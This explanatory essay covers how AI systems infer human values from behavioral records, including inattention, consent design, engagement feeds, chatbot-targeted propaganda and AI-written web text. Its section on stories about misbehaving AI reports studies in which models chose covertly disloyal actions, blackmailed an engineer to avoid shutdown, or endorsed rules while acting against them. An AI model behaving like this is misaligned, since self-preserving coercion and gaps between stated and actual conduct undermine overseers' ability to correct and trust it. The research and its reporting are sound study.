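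In 2021, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl showed another way to recover preferences, using changes in price. If customers consider every plan an insurer offers, a small rise in the price of plan A should move as many people to plan B as the same rise in B's price moves to A. But if most customers have plan A and don't look at alternatives until their own premium goes up, raising A's price might add three percentage points to B's share, while raising B's price by the same amount adds only one point to A's. The size of such differences shows how many people weren't paying attention. In a laboratory experiment, the method recovered both preferences and attention from choices alone. None of the collections of records described so far has prices, but researchers could perhaps vary the effort that recording takes instead.

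Levon Barseghyan and colleagues, also in 2021, assumed much less and accepted a less exact answer. Their method needs only the full list of options and the smallest number of them a person might have considered. If someone passed five kinds of bird, noticed at least four and photographed one, that bird must be among their two favorites, because they missed at most one they liked better. If they might have noticed only three, it is among their top three.

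"Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences" analyzes the deductibles that households chose for car insurance, without assuming that each household considered every option. More than three quarters of households made choices that the model could explain only if they had overlooked some of the options. With this allowed for, a low level of risk aversion could account for the data. An observer who assumed that everyone had compared all the deductibles could mistake inattention for an unusual attitude to risk.

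### Preferences and mistakes

The methods for unnoticed options assume that people pick the best option they notice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without any such assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior. If π is the person's behavior in every possible situation, then

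p(R) = π

The observer knows the behavior π and wants to find the reward function R, but every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces π. The table gives four explanations of why Alice, from the household robot example, walks around the vase.

| What Alice wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| An intact vase | She acts sensibly |
| A broken vase | She always does what serves her goals worst |
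| Nothing in particular | She walks around the vase whatever she wants |
| To take exactly the steps she takes | She acts sensibly |

The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. Watching Alice in more rooms wouldn't help, because the reversals would cancel out in every room.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The last two can be simpler still, because they just restate the behavior. A realistic account of a person must include many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will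 pay for wine.

The result for the reversed pair is proved, assuming a reasonable programming language. The claim that the realistic account is more complex is a conjecture, supported by how much people disagree about what is rational and how long philosophers have failed to settle the question.

A system that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever policy it follows, under at least one of the possible reward functions that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

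Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. A player with a very strong hand calls after her opponent has been betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could observe how she reached her decision, and interpret it correctly, could tell which goal she had.

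### How modest assumptions help

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann draw this conclusion themselves, and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let machines infer preferences too.

If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, we can rule out the broken-vase explanation of Alice's behavior. If we also assume that people care mainly about results rather than particular movements, it is implausible that she wants to take exactly those steps. Neither assumption follows from watching her, but few people would dispute either.

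Psychology can add more detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies that infer preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. They also see promise in starting with a roughly rational planner and adjusting it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. The forum post *Data for IRL* recommends building psychological models of decision-making into the inference.

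False beliefs are harder to deal with. In an example from the same post, someone in a hurry takes the long way because they don't know about a shortcut, and a system that assumes they know about it infers that they enjoy something along the route. A model of biased reasoning wouldn't fix this, because the person reasoned well. As with doctors' test orders, the observer needs to know what the person believed, and the simplest way to find out may be to ask.

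Some uncertainty about what people value remains even when the observer knows how they plan. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. For example, someone who chooses a little unreliably might photograph an owl rather than a crow 73% of the time if owls are worth 1 point to them and crows 0. The percentage is the same if owls are worth 6 and crows 5, or if owls are worth −4 and crows −5. These choices show which bird the person prefers and by how much, but not whether they like either.

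This matters for a system that has to decide whether to bring the person any birds at all, but not for one that only has to choose between owls and crows. Skalse and colleagues also found that some ambiguities are harmless in the setting where the data came from but can lead to bad decisions in a setting that works differently.

### Treating a record as a choice

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a general model in 2020 that could treat recording as a choice. They call it reward-rational choice. It covers many kinds of feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations, switching a robot off, and the state of a room. In each case a person picks an option c from a choice set, which contains everything they could have done instead, and

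P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r) over the choice set

where r(c) is how good the results of the option are for the person and β is how reliably the person picks better options. A system that sees the choice can use this formula to work out which rewards would make it likely.

For a photograph, the choice set might be to photograph the owl, photograph the crow, or keep walking. The system also needs information about what each option leads to, which can differ from what the photograph shows. Photographing a burst pipe, for example, leads to an insurance claim. The formula allows for this difference, but someone has to supply the information.

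The choice set is just as important. Suppose a walker likes owls more than crows but takes ten photographs of crows and none of owls, because the only owls on the route were asleep and went unnoticed. A system wrongly assumes that an owl was available each time, and compares the possibility that owls are worth 1 point and crows 0 with the reverse. With β at 1, the chance of a crow photograph is 27% under the first possibility and 73% under the second. Each photograph therefore multiplies the odds that the walker prefers crows by about 2.7, and all ten multiply them by about 22,000. With the correct choice set, the photographs would provide no evidence about how much the walker likes owls.

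In 2021, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found that some wrong choice sets neither help nor harm a robot's inferences on average, while others lead it to infer the opposite of what it should. The walker's case is one of the harmful ones, and more photographs would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

### How settings change who shares data

People often have to agree to share their records before anyone can learn from them, and the way a company asks affects who agrees. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, measured this in an online experiment with 5,028 American Facebook users. For each price on a list, participants said whether they would share their posts, likes, profile or list of friends with researchers and advertisers. They then typed the lowest price they would accept.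 A lottery decided whose answers would count, and those people received money if they sent in their data.

The survey preselected "yes" for each price for some participants, "no" for others, and nothing for the rest. The listed prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. Preselecting "yes" instead of "no" lowered the price people asked by 22%, and using the lower price range instead of the higher one lowered it by 37%. But with the lower range, refusals to share at any price rose from 15.5% to 21.2%.

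The default had about the same proportional effect on people however much they valued their data (correlation −0.04), but the price list had more effect on people who valued their data less (−0.46). The evidence that framing changes who shares, as well as how many, therefore comes mainly from the price list. Together, the default and price list most affected younger, poorer and less educated people. In a simulation where a company used the combination of default and price list that brought in the most data, poorer people were more willing to share than richer people at any given price. Averaged over all the combinations, the two groups were about equally willing.

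A company could avoid much of this bias by collecting slightly less data. In an earlier version of the study, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) estimated that switching from the combination that collected the most data to the one with the least bias would cut the bias by about 46% and the amount of data by about 8%.

A randomly assigned default can also serve as an instrument. It changes whether people share their posts but can't change what they posted last year, so researchers could use it to estimate what the missing posts are like. The default wouldn't satisfy the exclusion restriction in a study of how much people value privacy, because it changed the prices that researchers would use to measure that value.

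*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 563 Americans installed a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners. The extension randomly varied the banner's design, but not what happened by default when someone closed it. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on websites the researchers sent them to and 61% of the time during a week of ordinary browsing.

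Moving the "reject all" button behind an extra click reduced rejections on the assigned websites from 24% to about 6%. Hiding the "accept all" button reduced acceptance from 65% to about 19%. Changing the order or color of the buttons had little effect. People with the same opinions about cookies would therefore leave very different records depending on the banner.

During ordinary browsing, people closed the neutral banner without choosing 22% of the time. Most American websites treat this as acceptance, but 52% of participants thought it meant rejection. Farronato and colleagues could correct for this confusion because they had surveyed participants about what they believed. They estimated that people meant to accept in 62% of choices during ordinary browsing and to reject in 30%, almost the same as on the assigned websites.

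### Choice, preference and welfare

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices are a poor guide to what is good for people. His argument would apply even if an observer had a perfect baseline, a good instrument, the correct choice sets and an accurate model of human error. Economists had often used a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what the person prefers and what makes the person better off. Sen thought these three things only sometimes coincide.

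Amartya Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels sick on hearing about torture and acts to stop it is acting out of sympathy, and stopping it makes them feel better. If hearing about it doesn't make them feel worse off, but they act because they think it is wrong, they are acting out of commitment. They may then knowingly choose something that leaves them worse off than another option would have.

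Manners and social rules can also lead people to choose something other than what they prefer. In one of Sen's later examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. An observer might infer opposite preferences from the two cases, although the guest wanted an apple in both. Similarly, a mourner may take no photographs at a funeral because it would be disrespectful, even though the day is one of the most important of their life.

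An economist could reply that the guest was choosing between taking an apple politely and taking one rudely, so the guest's preferences were consistent. This is reasonable, but to describe the options correctly, the observer must already understand the rules of politeness, which the choices alone don't reveal.

Sen's objection damages claims about welfare more than claims about values. Someone who secretly keeps a diary in a prison camp risks punishment and may be worse off for writing it. If they write it so that the world will learn what happened, the diary is good evidence of something they want protected. Another prisoner might keep a similar diary because writing is a comfort. A reader would need to know why each prisoner wrote in order to tell the two cases apart.

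## Risks of acting on values inferred from records

Social media feeds already act on what they infer from people's records. The software treats a reply to a post, or a long pause over it, as a sign that the person wants more like it, and chooses the next posts to match. It then learns from how people respond to those posts. A wrong inference can therefore harm the people who are shown the wrong posts and distort the records that later systems learn from.

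### Feeds that follow attention

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, although the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. A platform that aims only to make its users happy can make the same mistake.

In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Every item in a feed has a chance p of appealing to the impulsive side, which then goes straight on to the next item. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q, and otherwise has had enough and gets nothing from any further items. Until then, each item is worth v on average. The time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere. If the person visits at all, these assumptions give

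average items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value to the person = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the items they viewed after they'd had enough. Suppose someone wants ten items on average (q = 0.9), each worth 2 points, and could have spent the time each item takes on something worth 1 point.

| Chance that an item pulls the person on to the next | Average items viewed | Net value |
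|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 29 | −9 |

In the last row, the person would be better off never opening the app. The reflective side decides whether to visit, so the person quits. A platform that measured only how much people viewed would see steady improvement until its heaviest users suddenly left.

The platform could also have lengthened visits by offering better posts. If the reflective side wanted 20 items and nothing appealed to the impulsive side, the person would view 20 items and gain 20 points. A visit of about 20 items can therefore be worth 1 point or 20, and its length doesn't show which. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small amounts of other data to distinguish content that is like chips from content that is like salad, which a host can safely refill. Their model assumes that the reflective side's wishes are the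 person's real ones, but someone who enjoys an idle evening might disagree.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this gap among 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm picked posts by predicting engagement, such as replies and reposts. The users then rated all the posts without being told which feed each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

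| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users said they wanted the posts it chose only slightly more than the newest posts, and they wanted its political posts less than the newest political ones. The gap between what held users' attention and what they said they wanted was therefore mostly about politics.

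One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten posts each user most wanted to see out of roughly 20. These posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's choices.

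Asking people therefore fixed one problem but may have worsened another, since users would see less of what their opponents think. When the researchers broke ties in favor of posts without hostility, hostile content fell sharply without increasing users' exposure to their own side. A platform could get better results because it would have far more than 20 posts to choose from. The study's users were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study didn't measure lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility.

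### Text written to influence models

Once a system acts on records, people have a reason to create records to influence what it does. Milli and colleagues note that a ranking algorithm can lead people to post more of what it rewards. An angry post written to get attention is weak evidence of what its author cares about.

Such records have the most influence on subjects that few other people write about. Suppose 30 of 100 pages about a small company are favorable, and the company publishes 200 favorable pages about itself. The favorable share rises from 30% to 77%. If there had been 100,000 pages to begin with, the same 200 would raise the share only from 30% to 30.1%.

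The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Few people visit the sites, and NewsGuard concluded that the sites were meant to influence chatbots. When it tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, they repeated the claims about a third of the time.

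Seven of the chatbots cited the network's articles directly, so at least some of the influence came from searching the web rather than from training. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found that chatbots repeated such claims much less often, and mainly on questions that reputable sources had barely covered. Both tests concerned false claims about events, so they don't show that planted text has changed what a model treats as valuable.

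People can also openly write text for models to learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of thousands of stories about AI from a team called Hyperstition in some of their experiments on making models behave better. They acknowledge that bad actors could use any technique for shaping a model's values to instill their own.

Developers could count independent authors rather than pages, much as researchers who estimate park visits count photographers rather than photographs. If 150 sites publish the same article, the article would count once. This method works less well if someone has an AI system rewrite the article for each site, because the copies then look like the work of different people.

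### AI-written text in the record

AI systems now write a substantial part of the web, even when nobody intends to influence other models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train models on. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

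Other estimates differ because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

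The Pew figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but counted only pages the detector flagged as written or substantially edited by AI. Visokay and colleagues also counted lighter editing and adjusted for the detectors' mistakes, which may explain much of the difference.

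Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's finding that AI's share of new articles had stopped growing. AI's share of all pages could still be rising, because new articles contain a larger share of AI text than older pages do.

A person usually decides to publish an AI-written page, so its subject may show what that person cares about. But many of the details and words come from the model. Bestvater and colleagues tracked words that are especially common in AI writing, such as "vibrant", "enduring" and "pivotal", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. These words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 between early 2023 and early 2026. Someone who used word counts to study culture, as researchers have done with Google Books, might think people had come to care more about things that endure.

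The larger worry is that models will learn from text written by earlier models and gradually lose rare content. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote increasingly poor and repetitive text.

Rare views can disappear when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses a minority's view, and the next model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if the previous model expresses the view at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of the new documents contains it. If none does, no later model can learn the view from this text.

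The main objection is that developers don't throw away their human-written text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every round of training, quality fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models don't collapse if each round adds new text to the old instead of replacing it. Developers therefore seem able to avoid losing minority views completely. But if AI text rarely expresses those views, their share of the total will still shrink.

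Developers can keep text from before 2022 and favor sites with less AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most central sites, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. But favoring central sites would reduce the influence of ordinary people's writing, much as quality filters do.

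Talking to models may also change people's views, which then enter the record. Qiu, who led *ProgressGym*, also led *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that models entrench people's beliefs by learning them and repeating them back. The researchers tested this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, by measuring the diversity of concepts people mentioned.

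If models influence what people talk about, the diversity of those topics might change abruptly when OpenAI replaces one version with another. The researchers found strong evidence of this for two versions and ambiguous evidence for a third. They also found evidence of a long-term trend among users of GPT-4, but no clear evidence of one among users of GPT-3.5.

These results don't establish that the models changed anyone's beliefs, because a new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring it different tasks. The analysis that followed individual users could help rule this out, but it gave only tentative support. A stronger test would randomly assign people to different versions and survey their beliefs before and after.

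### Stories about misbehaving AI

People rarely write stories about AI systems that do their jobs without incident, just as they rarely write about planes that land safely. A model that learns how AI systems behave from the stories people do write could come to behave like the AI systems in them.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, they removed most of this text. For two others, they added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals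 or secretly loyal to the model's own.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

| Text about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
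| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI made the model choose misaligned actions more often. Adding good examples helped far more than removing the text did, and this carried over to the second set. The documents about misbehaving AI had only a small effect, which didn't carry over.

Next, all four models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose misaligned actions 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model that had seen extra examples of good behavior. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so most of the benefit remained.

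After post-training, the model that had seen the added bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behavior if it has seen more of it.

The models were small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The post-training was also simpler than what leading developers use, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. More thorough post-training might remove more of the difference.

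Anthropic found signs of the same problem in its models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a character.

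In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Explaining the reasons for good behavior also helped. Misaligned behavior fell from 22% to 15% with examples in which a model only avoided the harmful action, and to about 3% when the model also discussed its ethical reasons.

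Results from a different setting suggest that such gains can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose crews for fictional trading ships. It first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

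The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, and repeated the training. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before. The hacking tests showed a similar gap between a model's statements and its actions.

The original 8,192 examples couldn't show which motive was right, because both motives predicted the same choices. The model relied on the documents to choose between them, but 164 clear examples were enough to override the documents. Tice and colleagues' post-training probably contained little that contradicted the good examples, which may be why the examples' effect lasted. Developers who add good stories about AI still need to check that the rest of the training doesn't reward the opposite behavior.

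Adding such stories also means that the model no longer learns only from what people chose to record, because the developers decide what good behavior is and write it into the record themselves. This may well be safer, but the result is then evidence of the developers' values.

### What people never chose to reveal

A correct inference can also do harm, because people may not want anyone to know what their records reveal. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. Yet fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay. The predictions relied mostly on likes that seem harmless on their own, such as those for musicians or television shows.

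Agreeing to share a record is different from agreeing to every inference someone could draw from it. People can't easily judge what a list of likes reveals, because that depends on patterns in other people's data. Keeping a trait such as sexual orientation private doesn't help much, because if enough volunteers share both their likes and their orientation, a model can learn the connection and apply it to someone who shared only likes.

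The consent people give can be a poor guide to what they want, as the experiment with cookie banners showed. A click on a banner is weak evidence that someone agreed even to the cookies, so a company would have little basis for treating it as consent to infer that person's values.

The law offers some protection when records reveal sensitive traits. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the same special protection as an explicit statement of it. Developers can also avoid inferring sensitive traits, use an inference only for the purpose the person agreed to, and let people see and delete what a system has inferred. Letting people see these inferences creates another risk, because a list of inferred traits is itself a sensitive record that someone could steal or demand to see.

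An inference can also be wrong, and the person may never find out. Someone who researches a disease for a friend may start to see advertisements for treatments, but can't correct the error without knowing what the system inferred.

### Instructions before inference

Developers have to decide which evidence a model should follow when a person's records and requests conflict. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models also need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation.

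A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the Spec, a model should adjust to the user's history without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information.

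Suppose someone who has ordered vegetarian food for years asks an assistant to order a steak. The history would be a good reason to choose a vegetarian dish if the person hadn't said what to order, but it is a poor reason to replace the steak, because the person may be ordering for a guest or may have changed their diet.

The Spec warns in particular against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. It gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, which engages the reflective side that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

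Instructions don't have unlimited authority either. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

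It is reasonable to use records as a starting guess and correct it by asking people directly. A few direct answers can remove a bias in how people made the records, which more records of the same kind would not do. Ratings of random songs served this purpose in the Yahoo! music study. The ordinary ratings were still useful because they supplied nearly all the information about individual tastes.

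Records can also help a system decide when to ask. Asking makes sense when

chance the guess is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which restaurant someone wants, and interrupting them to ask costs the equivalent of $1. If a wrong booking would cost $50, the expected loss from guessing is $5, so the assistant should ask. If it is deciding which restaurant to list first, and a mistake would cost $2, the expected loss is 20 cents, so it should go ahead without asking.

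This rule works only if the system's confidence is justified. A system can become almost certain of something false, as the example of the unnoticed owls showed. So when a mistake would be serious or irreversible, the system should ask even if the records seem to leave little doubt.

Asking people what they want also has limits. People leave things out of their instructions, as Alice did with the vase. The robot could at least notice that the vase is unbroken and ask whether she wants to keep it. But people tire of questions and may answer carelessly or agree to whatever a system suggests.

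Following one person's instructions may affect other people. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a loud party has made their own wishes clear, but not their neighbors'. The Spec tells models to consider the circumstances of everyone affected. If the assistant can't ask the neighbors, their past complaints about noise may be the best evidence of what they want.
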